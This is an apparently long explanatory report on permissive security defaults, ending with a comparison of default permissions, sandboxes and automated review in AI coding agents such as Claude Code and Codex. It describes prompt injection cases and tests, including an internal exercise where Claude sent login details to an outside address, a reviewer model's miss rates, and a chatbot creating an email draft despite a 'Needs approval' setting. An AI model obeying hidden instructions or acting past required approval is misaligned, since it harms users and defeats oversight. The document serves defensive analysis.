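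Twenty-six years later, about a quarter of tested networks still let forged packets out. CAIDA, a research center at the University of California San Diego, runs the Spoofer project, in which volunteers install a program that tries to send forged packets to CAIDA's servers. In November 2026, CAIDA's *State of IP Spoofing* listed 777 networks with usable tests from the past year, excluding tests run behind routers that rewrite addresses. Of these, 202 (26%) let at least some forged packets out. The Internet Society (2013) reported an estimate of about 25%. Volunteers are not a random sample, so the one-point difference is not meaningful, but there is no sign of improvement. *Martians Among Us* (2025) found that a growing number of networks pass on packets with source addresses that are valid only inside a home or office.

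The main reason is that filtering protects other people's networks rather than the provider's own. The best evidence comes from *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* (Luckie, Beverly and colleagues, 2019), which identified 438 tested networks where filtering should have been easy because each had a single provider that could work out the valid addresses automatically. Even so, 21.5% of them let forged packets out, compared with 25.2% of all tested networks. If technical difficulty were the main obstacle, the gap should have been much wider.

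CAIDA's researchers sent 1,877 private emails to persuade networks that had failed the test to make repairs, but the emails had no measurable effect on forged packets going out. In April 2018 they began naming such networks each month on public mailing lists, and repairs rose from 10.6 to 21.5 a month. Publicity probably helped, although Brazil, where many of the repairs took place, was also training its network operators at the time. But for every block of addresses that the researchers saw repaired, they found nearly 13 with no sign of repair. CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Mar 2026* (2026) lists six networks in the United States and Canada as improved that month.

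Voluntary pledges did no better. When members of one pledge scheme had probably tested their own networks, 11% of the networks could send forged packets. When the tests more likely came from visitors, 25% could, about the same as for networks in general. Luckie and colleagues also heard that a US government purchasing standard had included filtering until cloud providers called it too hard to implement. This is only an anecdote, but they point out that many cloud providers sell protection against the attacks that filtering would prevent.

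Refusing mail from open relays got many of them closed, but refusal does not work against networks that let out forged packets. A mail server can see the real address of the relay that connects to it, so its owner knows which machine to refuse. The victim of a forged packet doesn't know which network let it out. Outsiders can't check a network either, because the test has to run on a machine inside it. Liability is also weaker, because a victim would have to prove where the attack came from.

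### Packages that run code during installation

Programmers build much of their software from packages, which are pieces of code that other people publish. When a developer installs a package with npm, npm also fetches every package it depends on. Until July 2026, npm then ran any install scripts in all of these packages. An install script is a set of commands that a package's author includes to prepare it for use, for example by compiling part of it. *RIP post/preinstall scripts* (2026), a mock obituary by the security company Semgrep, described this as handing control of the machine to every one of those packages.

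In January 2016 Sam Saccone showed npm's developers how a worm could spread this way. CERT/CC's *npm fails to restrict the actions of malicious npm packages* (2016) published the method that March:

1. A developer who is logged in to npm installs an infected package.
2. Its install script publishes new versions of the developer's own packages, with the worm added.
3. Other people's projects accept small updates automatically, so their next installation fetches an infected version.
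4. The script runs on their machines and repeats the process.

Four days after Saccone's report, npm's developers confirmed that the feature worked as intended. npm's *Package install scripts vulnerability* argued that install scripts were useful enough to outweigh the risk of worms, and that the company could halt all publishing if a worm appeared. Users who disagreed could turn scripts off. Bruant (2016), in *Defeating the npm worm*, objected that npm had not addressed the threat, because it had left every default unchanged. Snyk's *How to prevent malicious packages* (2016) called the problem more an insecure default than a vulnerability.

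Two years later an attacker put a worm into eslint-scope, a package with 59 million downloads. Jamie writes in *How to build an npm worm* that npm shut it down well but was also lucky, because a bug stopped the worm from spreading and exposed it at once. npm kept the default, and the power to halt publishing did not prevent a large outbreak in September 2025. According to CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), a worm called Shai-Hulud compromised more than 500 packages and searched developers' machines for login credentials.

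In June 2026, GitHub, which owns npm, announced in *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) that install scripts from other people's packages would no longer run by default. Developers must now approve them, and npm saves the approvals in a list within the project. An earlier version already warned developers about scripts that would stop running. The change shipped in July, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). Most packages have no install script, so most developers lose little, but packages that compile code for a particular machine may fail until someone approves their scripts.

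The worms probably prompted npm to block install scripts by default. The npm team named Shai-Hulud among the attacks that the new defaults were meant to stop, and ten years of argument had achieved nothing. But a worm was not necessary. Robert points out in *For sixteen years, npm install executed arbitrary code shipped by any* that the rival tool pnpm had blocked install scripts in January 2025, eight months before Shai-Hulud. By the time npm followed, three other rivals also blocked them, which had shown that developers could live with the safe setting. npm still leaves another protection off by default, a waiting period before installing newly published versions. The wait gives others time to spot an attack, and pnpm sets it to 24 hours.

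Older copies of npm still run the scripts. On 11 July 2026, three days after the release, an attacker published a version of the jscrambler package with a script that stole passwords and other credentials. SC Media's *Jscrambler npm package version 8.14.0 contained a malicious infostealer* (2026) says the attack bypassed npm's recent protections. But npm 12 blocks unapproved scripts of this type, so the script presumably put at risk mostly people who had not upgraded.

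Attackers can also run malware without install scripts. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes malware placed in a package's ordinary code, which runs when a program uses the package. OpenSourceMalware objects that the new default will push attackers to places that security companies watch less closely, much as spammers moved from relays to proxies. But it also expects fewer large attacks through npm, which would be a gain.

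### Desktop programs and phone apps

The malicious jscrambler script could steal browser data and cryptocurrency wallets because of an older default, which normally lets a desktop program open any file its user can, even without administrator rights. It also lets a free PDF converter read its user's tax returns. This default violates the principle of least privilege, which dates back to at least 1975.

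On phones, each app has its own storage, which other apps cannot read, and has to ask before it uses the camera, contacts or location. Phone makers have tightened these rules over time. For years an Android app with one broad permission could read everything in the phone's shared storage, and Google began to narrow that access in 2019. But no phone maker ever had to stop millions of existing programs from reading all of a user's files.

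Apple separated iPhone apps from one another when it opened its app store in 2008, but it waited until 2019 to require Mac programs to get the user's permission before opening files in the Documents, Desktop or Downloads folder. Although the two products had many of the same customers, Apple moved much more slowly on the Mac, partly because old programs depended on broad access. People also use desktops differently. A backup program has to read everything, and a programmer's tools constantly work on each other's files.

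Phones also block forged source addresses on the device itself. Luckie and colleagues wanted to offer their test as a phone app, but neither Android nor iOS lets apps send forged packets unless the owner has removed the phone's built-in restrictions.

### The five conditions

The cases suggest five conditions that make a permissive default easier to end:

- Harm reaches someone able to respond. The people who lose money, data or service can change the setting, or can put pressure on whoever controls it.
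- The safe setting costs most users little. Most people can carry on with their work after the change.
- Few parties control the default. A handful of decisions determines the setting in most new copies.
- The safe setting can be stated as a test. An outsider can follow a fixed procedure and find out whether a product passes.
- Old copies get replaced. Within a few years, owners update, repair or discard most of the installed base.

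The lags in the first table are rough because they start from different kinds of early warning. The lag for administrator accounts starts with Windows XP, and the lag for shared passwords starts with Mirai.

| Case | Who was harmed | Who could change the default | Cost of the safe setting | Warning to new default | Installed base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open relays | Relay owners, people who received spam | Mail software developers, repackagers | Low once traveling staff could log in | About 1 year | Owners repaired many servers |
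| Administrator accounts | PC owners | Microsoft | High, as many programs failed | Over 5 years, for a partial change | Mostly waited for a new version |
| Open databases | Database owners, people in the data | Developers, image builders | One setting for MongoDB, much more for Elasticsearch | 1 to 6½ years | Old copies stayed open |
| Shared passwords | Mostly websites under attack | Many manufacturers and suppliers | Low, mainly factory work and support | About 3½ years (California), 7½ (UK) | The bans left old devices alone |
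| Forged addresses | Targets of attacks | Tens of thousands of networks, or a few router makers | Low for simple networks | None after 26 years | A quarter of tested networks still allow it |
| npm install scripts | Developers and their employers | GitHub | Low for most packages | 10 years | Older versions still run scripts |
| Desktop file access | Computer users | Microsoft, Apple, Linux developers | High, as programs share files | No general change after 50 years | Old programs still expect access |

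The second table gives a verdict on each condition. "Break" marks a condition that failed although the default changed at least partly.

| Case | Harm reaches a responder | Low cost | Few in control | Testable | Old copies replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open relays | Yes, once mail bounced | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Mostly |
| Administrator accounts | Partly | No (break) | Yes | Yes | Slowly |
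| Open databases | Yes, once criminals deleted data | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Slowly |
| Shared passwords | No (break) | Yes | No (break) | Yes | No (break) |
| Forged addresses | No | Mostly | No | Only from inside | No |
| npm install scripts | Yes, once worms spread | Yes | Yes | Yes | Too early to say |
| Desktop file access | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | PCs yes, programs no |

Shared passwords are the clearest exception to the pattern. The harm fell on outsiders and there were many manufacturers, yet two governments acted. A law can overcome both obstacles, though it still needs a test that an inspector can carry out. Different ways of changing a default therefore seem to need different conditions. Refusal works only if the person with the unsafe setting notices it, and platform policy requires a platform owner who controls the default.

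A platform owner can also change a default when the safe setting has serious drawbacks. Microsoft did so, but it settled on a compromise that it is still trying to replace. Such drawbacks are also the best explanation for why desktop file access has stayed permissive, even though a few companies have long been in control.

A vendor can ship a version with a safe default no matter how many old copies remain in use. Replacing those copies therefore affects how long the harm continues after the default changes more than it affects whether the default changes.

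Testability comes closest to separating the defaults that changed from those that survived. An outsider could test for the safe setting in every case where the default changed, but can't fully do so in the two cases where it survives. On desktop computers, for example, a tester can confirm that a program has no access to files, but there is no standard procedure for deciding which files a photo editor should be able to access.

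None of this is strong evidence. Five yes-or-no conditions allow 32 combinations, and there are only seven cases, so many other explanations would fit equally well. The conditions also come from the cases they are supposed to explain, and a cost is easy to judge "low" when we know the change happened. We also can't estimate from these cases how often permissive defaults end, because nobody has a list of all the defaults that people once warned about.

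### From these cases to AI agents

A simple argument connects these cases to AI agents:

1. The defaults of AI agents are permissive in the same sense as the historical ones.
2. The conditions that made at least one lever work in the past hold for agents.
3. A lever that worked under certain conditions will usually work again where they hold.
4. So that lever can be expected to change the defaults of agents.

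The argument requires only one lever to work, so showing that regulation, for example, would fail does not refute it. But each of its three premises faces a serious objection.

Agent defaults may not be permissive in the same sense. The owner of a database loses nothing by blocking strangers. But an agent that repairs a program may have to read any file in the project, run commands and download packages, and its user can't list all of that in advance. If most users need most of this access, the default grants no more than they need and so isn't permissive. On this view, the agent default most resembles one of the two that survived, which lets desktop programs read their user's files.

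Testability is the condition most likely to fail. An inspector can check whether an agent can write outside a certain folder or reach the internet. But an agent can also do harm with access its user meant it to have, for example by emailing a confidential file to the wrong person from an account it is supposed to use. So a product could pass every test of its settings and still be unsafe in the way that matters most to its users.

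The objection to the third premise is that the conditions are a poor guide to when a default will change. In 2016 npm had a single owner, a safe setting that would have inconvenienced most users little, and a published description of the worm that came later, yet the default lasted another ten years. Most of the other changes took between one and eight years. An agent's maker may redesign the product several times in that period, so by the time a lever works, hardly anyone may still use the setting it changes.

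## What AI agents may do by default

Two settings, the network binding and the password, determined who could access a database. An AI agent's default combines at least five settings, and a vendor can be strict about one and loose about another.

### Five settings and one bug fix

A language model only produces text. The agent framework, which is the software around the model, turns some of that text into actions. Its settings determine what the agent can do:

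- Instructions: whose words the agent acts on.
- Tools: which kinds of action it can take, such as running shell commands or opening web pages.
- Reach: which files and network addresses those tools can touch.
- Credentials: whose accounts and passwords the actions use.
- Approval: which actions have to wait until a person, or another program, allows them.

Suppose an online shop sometimes applies a discount code twice. A customer reports this on the shop's public bug tracker, and a developer tells an agent to fix it. The agent reads the report and the code, runs the tests, installs a missing package, edits two files and runs the tests again. It then sends the change to the shop's repository, the shared store of the code and its history.

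| Setting | What the bug fix needs | What a loose setting also permits |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The developer's request | Obeying a command that a stranger hid in the bug report |
| Tools | Reading, editing, testing, installing one package | Any shell command, including one that deletes files |
| Reach | The project's folder and the package site | Reading the developer's tax returns and sending them anywhere |
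| Credentials | The right to propose a change to this repository | Everything the developer's accounts can do, such as changing the live shop |
| Approval | A look at the change before customers get it | Publishing the change before anyone has read it |

A strict setting can also limit the harm that permissive ones allow. A hidden command to upload the developer's login keys works only if the agent obeys it, can read the keys, can reach the attacker's server and doesn't have to ask permission.

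Instructions are the hardest of the five to restrict, because the developer's request and the customer's report reach the model as the same kind of text. Prompt injection exploits this by hiding instructions in material the agent reads. The agent may then follow them as if they came from its user. Users can make this easier by accident. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which lets whoever wrote the file direct the agent with the user's authority.

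Many developers also write rules for the agent in a text file in the project. Wang and colleagues compare this to asking the agent to promise to behave, because following the rules depends on the same model that a hidden command might trick.

### The same task in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. As Anthropic documented it in late November 2026, a session that a person starts in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code begins in "auto mode". In this mode a second model judges many of the agent's actions before they run, a method known as automated review, which replaced Claude Code's earlier approval prompts as the default. Claude Code handles a proposed action in this order:

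1. If the user has written a rule that allows or forbids the action, the rule usually decides.
2. Reading files and editing those in the project's folder mostly go ahead without review. The first time the agent's file tools read something outside the folder, Claude Code asks the user.
3. The reviewing model judges nearly everything else.

In the bug fix, the agent makes its edits without review. The reviewing model normally allows it to install packages that the project already lists and to push (send) its change to the repository. The agent can therefore go from the bug report to the finished change without asking the developer anything. It may even push to the main branch, the official version of the code, unless the repository itself blocks this. If the company automatically publishes whatever reaches that branch, the push would release the change to customers.

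The reviewing model blocks many other actions by default, including running a script straight from the internet, overwriting the repository's history, merging a change that no person has approved, and deleting a test that guards a security feature.

Claude Code also has a sandbox, which uses the operating system to limit the files and networks a program can reach, but Anthropic leaves it off by default. Without it, a shell command can reach whatever the developer can, and protection depends on the reviewing model's judgment. Even when turned on, the sandbox restricts only shell commands. The agent's own file tools follow separate rules, and some helper programs run with the developer's full access. In May 2026, Anthropic described a sandbox in which commands could write only inside the project's folder but read most of the computer.

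If the sandbox is on but can't start, perhaps because a Linux package is missing, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it. That is the opposite of a fail-safe default. Automated review is stricter, because Claude Code refuses an action when the reviewing server returns no verdict on it.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on the operating system. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of June 2026, Codex runs commands on a developer's own computer in a sandbox. The commands can write only to the project's folder and temporary folders, and the network is off. Codex can make the edits and run the tests in the bug fix without asking, but it has to ask before installing the package, because that needs the network. It also can't write to the hidden folder that holds the project's history, so it would have to ask before recording the change, and again before pushing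 it. The developer would probably answer about three questions.

On the developer's own computer, both agents normally work with the developer's accounts. Codex's cloud version instead runs in a container on OpenAI's machines, where a setup stage can use passwords and the network to install what the project needs. OpenAI removes the passwords before the agent starts and keeps the agent offline unless the user allows network access. The agent therefore can't steal the setup passwords if it obeys a hidden command, but it also can't do any part of the job that needs them.

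Each product's default depends on how and where it is started. When another program starts Claude Code without setting a permission mode, it begins in a stricter mode and refuses actions that would need approval. In a folder without version control, Codex recommends read-only access, presumably because the user couldn't easily undo the agent's changes.

### Seven products compared

The rows below for Claude Code and Codex come from their makers' documentation. Those for Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and the open-source coding agent Aider come from the survey by Wang and colleagues. The browser agent is ChatGPT's agent mode, which Michael and Roesner (2026) tested hands-on in *How Agents Ask for Permission*. Vendors change these settings often, so the older rows may be out of date.

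| Product | As of | Boundary on files and network | What the agent does without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Oct.–Nov. 2026 | Sandbox off by default | Edits the project; does other things if a reviewing model allows them |
| Codex, on the user's computer | June 2026 | Sandbox on; writes limited to the project and temporary folders, network off | Anything inside the sandbox |
| Gemini CLI | April 2026 | Sandbox available | Very little; the restricted default mode asks about each action |
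| Cursor | April 2026 | Sandbox available | Edits files, but asks about shell commands |
| GitHub Copilot, agent mode | April 2026 | Limited to a repository and a sandbox | Anything inside the sandbox |
| Aider | April 2026 | No sandbox | Classed in the survey as allowing all actions by default |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | May–June 2026 | Remote browser, not the user's own | Acts on websites, including Gmail |

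The makers of coding agents haven't agreed on a default. In the spring of 2026, a developer who switched from Gemini CLI to Aider without changing any settings would have gone from approving each action to having no sandbox.

ChatGPT's agent mode shows why a boundary on files isn't enough. In ordinary chat, ChatGPT asked for approval of every action that a permission covered. In agent mode, Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for the remote browser, and ChatGPT opened Gmail without asking. A remote browser keeps the agent away from the files on the user's computer, but many people would lose more from a misused email account than from a misused folder, since anyone who can read their email can reset their passwords on most websites.

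The name of a setting can also mislead. With its "Needs approval" permission selected, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking. When questioned, it replied that it had inferred permission from the request. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the testers could withdraw access to a folder only by using the operating system's controls or removing the app. The testers tried these products by hand and could not see their code, so the trials show that such things happen but not how often.

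### Most products offer limits, but not always by default

Wang and colleagues looked at 21 agent systems in use in April 2026, including coding agents, office assistants and toolkits for building agents. Sixteen let someone limit which tools, files or networks the agent can use. Fifteen had approval prompts, which let a person allow or refuse a single action before the agent takes it. Fourteen let users write policies, which ranged from formal rules to plain-language files that rely on the agent to follow them.

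These counts include features that do nothing until the user turns them on. Claude Code, for example, is one of the 16 with limits, although its sandbox is off by default. The counts therefore don't show how many of the 21 are safe for a person who keeps the default settings.

Part of the survey is also out of date. Wang and colleagues wrote that no deployed system trusted a model alone to decide whether an action was safe, which was a fair description of the defaults when they counted. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), from March, describes a default under which every file change and shell command needed approval, and presents auto mode as a preview. Anthropic made automated review the default on most paid plans from 14 August, as described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and an October update extended it to most Claude apps. By late November it was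 Claude Code's default on every plan. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reviewer that OpenAI added to Codex in April. In June, Codex users still had to turn it on.

The survey also found no product that checked each action against the user's request, a method that five academic papers proposed. Claude Code's reviewing model now does something close to this by blocking actions that go beyond the request. A preview of that model was already available in March, so the survey may have found no such product partly because Wang and colleagues defined the method narrowly.

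*Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Wei, 2026) gives a rougher picture of a wider group. It examined the source code of 70 publicly available agent projects and sorted them by how they separate the agent's tools from the rest of the computer.

| Isolation | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| None: tools run directly on the user's machine | 17% |
| Process separation: tools run as separate programs | 45% |
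| Containers | 31% |
| WebAssembly, a format for running code with only the abilities it is given | 7% |

Process separation gives limited protection because a separate program normally runs with the same user's rights and can usually open the same files. If so, about 62% of the projects had no real boundary on files. As with the survey's counts, a project that supports containers may still run without one until somebody sets one up.

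Wei found the projects by searching for phrases such as "AI agent" and "vibe coding", checking references in other papers, following links between projects and adding well-known examples, so they are not a random sample. The list closed on 23 March 2026. Wei left out very small programs, and 67 of the 70 projects were open source, so commercial products barely affect the percentages. A hobby project with a few dozen users also counts as much as a project with a million.

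Wei also reports that 89% of all projects combine containers with a set of security policies, which is impossible if only 31% use containers. The isolation shares may still be right, because they are simple counts and people rechecked 15 of the projects, but I would not rely on differences of a few percentage points.

### Servers that give agents their tools

Many agents connect to outside tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server might let an agent search a company's customer records or post to its calendar. Some servers run on the user's computer. Others are on the internet, where strangers may be able to use them, as they can an open database.

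Two studies tried to count the MCP servers that strangers can use. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched Shodan and FOFA, a similar search engine, for signs of the protocol. They found 28,715 candidates and sent each one the opening message of an MCP connection. Of these, 7,973 answered correctly. The researchers checked 100 of those that did, and all but one were MCP servers.

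In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) used eleven sources, including package libraries and directories where developers list their servers. Four scans in July 2026 confirmed 640 servers, and Padilla tested 414 of them for security problems.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| Servers confirmed | 7,973 | 640 |
| No credentials needed | 40.6% | 22.8% (106 of 464 in one scan) |
| No OAuth | 69.6% | 91.8% of the 414 tested |

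OAuth is a standard way for people to let a program use their account at a service without giving the program their password. The last row makes access look more open than it is, because a server without OAuth may still require a password-like key. The row above it measures open access better.

Padilla's percentages are also biased upward. Servers that answered the opening message with a demand for credentials were not counted as confirmed, so the study was more likely to miss well-protected servers. Correcting for this would lower Padilla's 22.8% and widen the gap with the larger study's 40.6%. The most likely explanation for the gap is that search engines for machines pick up many test servers that their owners never announced, while directories list servers meant for others to use.

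That fits what Zhou and colleagues found in a random sample of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them, but one was a company's internal customer database, where anyone could look up more than 5,000 records with names, addresses and phone numbers. Some servers may be open for good reason, since a server that returns public weather data has nothing to protect.

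Neither study covers servers on users' own computers or inside company networks, and neither shows how many of the servers an agent uses. Also, of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one scan, 193 had disappeared three days later.

MCP's rules have become stricter since 2024, but a server can still comply while being open to anyone. The first version had no authentication requirement for servers on the internet, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to MCP's origins as a way to connect programs on one machine. Redis had a similar history. Zhou and colleagues write that a March 2025 revision made OAuth 2.1 mandatory for authentication over the web, while Padilla writes that OAuth is optional in the protocol. Both can be right if a server need not authenticate anybody but should follow the OAuth rules if it does so over the web. Such a rule is about as weak as the 1999 advice to makers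 of mail servers, who only had to make it possible to restrict relaying.

Requiring OAuth wouldn't be enough by itself. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each server's implementation. These were the servers they could test from start to finish, so they may not be typical.

### Whether "permissive" means the same thing

An open MCP server that holds private data is permissive in the same way MongoDB was. Strangers can connect to it without a password, and requiring one is enough to keep them out.

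With an agent, a password doesn't separate the user from the attacker. If a developer's agent obeys a command hidden in a customer's bug report, it acts with the developer's credentials, so every login check succeeds. The remaining protections are to check how the agent uses its authority or to give it less, but it needs much of that authority to fix the bug.

The right limit also changes from task to task, whereas the programs that need a database usually stay the same from day to day. For example, a developer might give an agent 50 tasks a month. All of them need access to the project's files, 30 need the network, and one needs live customer data. A default that covers every task would let the agent read customer data during the 49 tasks that don't need it. If the default allows access only to the files, the agent has to stop and ask for permission in at least 30 tasks.

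Most developers need the network at some point in the month, so leaving it on doesn't give most users more than they need. It therefore doesn't meet the definition of a permissive default, but it does break the rule of least privilege in 20 of the 50 tasks. A database that accepted connections from strangers was permissive by that definition and also broke least privilege.

People also differ over what an agent should be allowed to do for the same task. Michael and Roesner imagine a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognized airlines. The rule would block a traveler who books through a small specialist agency, and it would allow too much for someone who never wants an agent to share a passport number.

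Some broad defaults may still be unnecessary. Codex shipped with the network off and writing confined to the project, so OpenAI evidently thought that users could start from there. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that a coding agent doesn't need to run all its commands without a sandbox, much as pnpm's users showed that developers could manage without automatic install scripts. Codex users have to answer more questions because of the restrictions, and some will turn them off. The case against letting an agent read the whole disk is stronger. An agent hardly ever needs files such as the developer's tax returns to fix a bug, and it can read them mainly because desktop programs always could.

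The objection that agents need most of their access is partly right. Most users want a coding agent to edit the project, run its tests and install its packages, so a default that allows those actions isn't permissive in the way the database defaults were. It becomes permissive in that way if it also lets the agent read every file on the computer.

A vendor could avoid some of the conflict by granting authority for one task, or even one command, at a time. Claude Code does this for network access when auto mode and the sandbox are both on. The agent lists the addresses a command needs, the reviewing model judges the list along with the command, and the permission ends when the command finishes. A user can also write "don't push" at the start of a task, and the reviewing model will block pushes. But Anthropic warns that this limit can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation,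 so anyone who needs a guarantee has to write a fixed rule.

An agent's permissions grow more often than they shrink. Wang and colleagues found that most products let a user widen an agent's access during a session, typically by clicking "always allow", and that few show how much access it has built up. After a month, an agent that started with a strict default may have nearly the same access as one that started with a loose default.

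Security specialists regard this work as unfinished. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts and leaders in industry and government what mattered most for AI security, and detailed permission systems for agents ranked third in importance. The paper discloses that one of its authors co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents, though the ranking came from the people consulted.

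## Why approval prompts gave way to automated review

Until the summer of 2026, Claude Code by default asked users to approve nearly every file change and shell command. Anthropic then gave most of those decisions to a second model, because users were approving almost everything. Anthropic's tests show that this model stops dangerous commands far more often than people who click through prompts do. The tests did not include a strict sandbox, which might have done better.

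### Why asking first looked safe

An approval prompt follows the fail-safe rule, because the agent can't change anything until a person allows it. It also comes close to least privilege, because approval of one command doesn't have to cover the next. The person answering knows the task, so they can adjust the agent's limits from one task to another, which a fixed list of permissions can't do.

According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the first version of Claude Code could read files freely but needed approval to write files, run commands or use the network. Anthropic thought this would work because most users were developers, who can read a shell command and see what it would delete. It didn't expect office workers to be able to do this, so the first version of Claude Cowork ran in a virtual machine with access to little beyond the folder its user had chosen.

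Prompts protect developers only if they read them. Within weeks of the launch, Anthropic noticed approval fatigue.

### What users did with the prompts

The first figure below is from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and the others are from Anthropic's August 2026 announcement of the new default.

| Measure in Claude Code | Share |
|---|---|
| Prompts that users approved, earlier data | 93% |
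| Prompts that users approved, August 2026 | 97% |
| Interactive sessions that started with permission checks bypassed | 25% |
| Active command-line users with a standing rule allowing some shell commands, June 2026 | 49.5% |
| Users who had bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |

As with the elevation prompts in Windows, a high approval rate proves little by itself. Anthropic adds that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they don't agree to everything. But people also reject a plan when they prefer another approach, and poor plans are probably much more common than dangerous commands.

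The standing rules are better evidence because the people who wrote them were removing prompts. Some rules were narrow, but 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. Suppose a developer tires of approving test scripts and allows every Python command. The agent can then write a Python script that deletes a folder and run it without asking. The developer still sees prompts for other commands and may believe that the agent can't delete anything without permission. The share of users with such standing rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

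Some experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. This way of supervising can be a sensible use of attention, but it works only if the user notices a problem before the harmful command runs.

### A sandbox with the network off

Anthropic's first replacement for most prompts was a sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains how it works once the user has turned it on:

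1. The agent proposes a shell command, and the operating system runs it with limits that also apply to any other program the command starts.
2. The command can change files only in the project's folder.
3. It has no direct network connection. A separate program outside the sandbox checks each address it tries to reach, and by default none is allowed.
4. If the command needs a new address, the user gets a prompt. Otherwise it runs without one.

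In Anthropic's internal use, this reduced prompts by 84%. Other companies may see a smaller drop if their work needs more outside services.

The file and network limits depend on each other. If only the files are restricted, a hijacked agent can send away anything it can read, and with only the network restricted, it may be able to change system files and escape the sandbox.

A sandbox can stop an attack without anyone recognizing it. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude a prompt that looked like routine work but included a step that sent login details to an outside address. Claude carried out that step in 24 of 25 attempts. A reviewer that checks whether an action matches the user's request would be little help, because the user's own prompt included the step. A sandbox that blocked access to either the file containing the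 login details or the outside address would have stopped the theft.

A sandbox can't detect when an agent misuses a permitted address. Outsiders showed Anthropic that an attacker could get files out of Claude Cowork through Anthropic's own service, which Cowork has to reach to work. Sandboxes also take maintenance, because each new tool may need access to more folders or addresses. That is probably why Anthropic left Claude Code's sandbox off by default, although OpenAI turned Codex's on.

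### A second model as the reviewer

The other replacement was automated review, the basis of auto mode. It handles riskier actions as follows:

1. When the agent reads a file or web page, a separate check looks for prompt injection and adds a warning if it finds any.
2. Before a risky action runs, the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it, or the files and web pages, which might contain hidden instructions.
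3. In a quick first stage, the model answers only whether to block the action, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the answer is yes, the model reasons about the action at more length and may allow it after all.
5. If it still blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic measured both stages before it made auto mode the default.

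| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000) | Real dangerous actions missed (52) | Simulated data thefts missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions the first has flagged, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch anything the first missed. In 500 ordinary actions, the first stage alone would interrupt the agent about 42 times, while both stages together would interrupt it twice. To get fewer interruptions, Anthropic accepted missing more than twice as many dangerous actions as the first stage would alone. Because the test included only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

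In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed change, and the agent might do so by overwriting the project's history, which the user probably hadn't agreed to.

### How far the new default spread

Auto mode became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. Enterprise customers kept the approval prompts until 28 September, when, according to Anthropic's changelog, auto mode became the default on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code.

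According to Anthropic's documentation from November, organizations that use its configuration for US health-privacy law still start with prompts, and any company can turn auto mode off. The extension to most other Claude apps, announced on 22 October for the following week, covered only the same consumer and team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before it reached their organizations.

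Codex users who turn on OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, will normally have both protections, because Codex's sandbox is already on.

In a test commissioned by Anthropic, the company Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model in Codex with Auto-review. This is weak evidence that Anthropic's reviewer helps, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Claude models without a reviewer. The Codex results are better evidence that review helps, since 19.03% of attempts succeeded when the same OpenAI model had full access. However, full access also removes Codex's sandbox, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon after the test.

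### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's main evidence for the new default is an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom a research company hired and paid. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study concerned permission prompts. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. Auto mode then judged the same commands.

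| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing model stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewing model allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People stopped 13.6% of the commands and the reviewing model stopped 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the model stopped alone. So keeping the prompts as a second check would have added very little, at least with people who answered them as these testers did.

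The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed the same. This looks like approval fatigue, though people who click quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. Fatigue during the session explains only a small part of the failure, because the testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early on. Many may have brought the habit of clicking "yes" from their ordinary work, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much harm.

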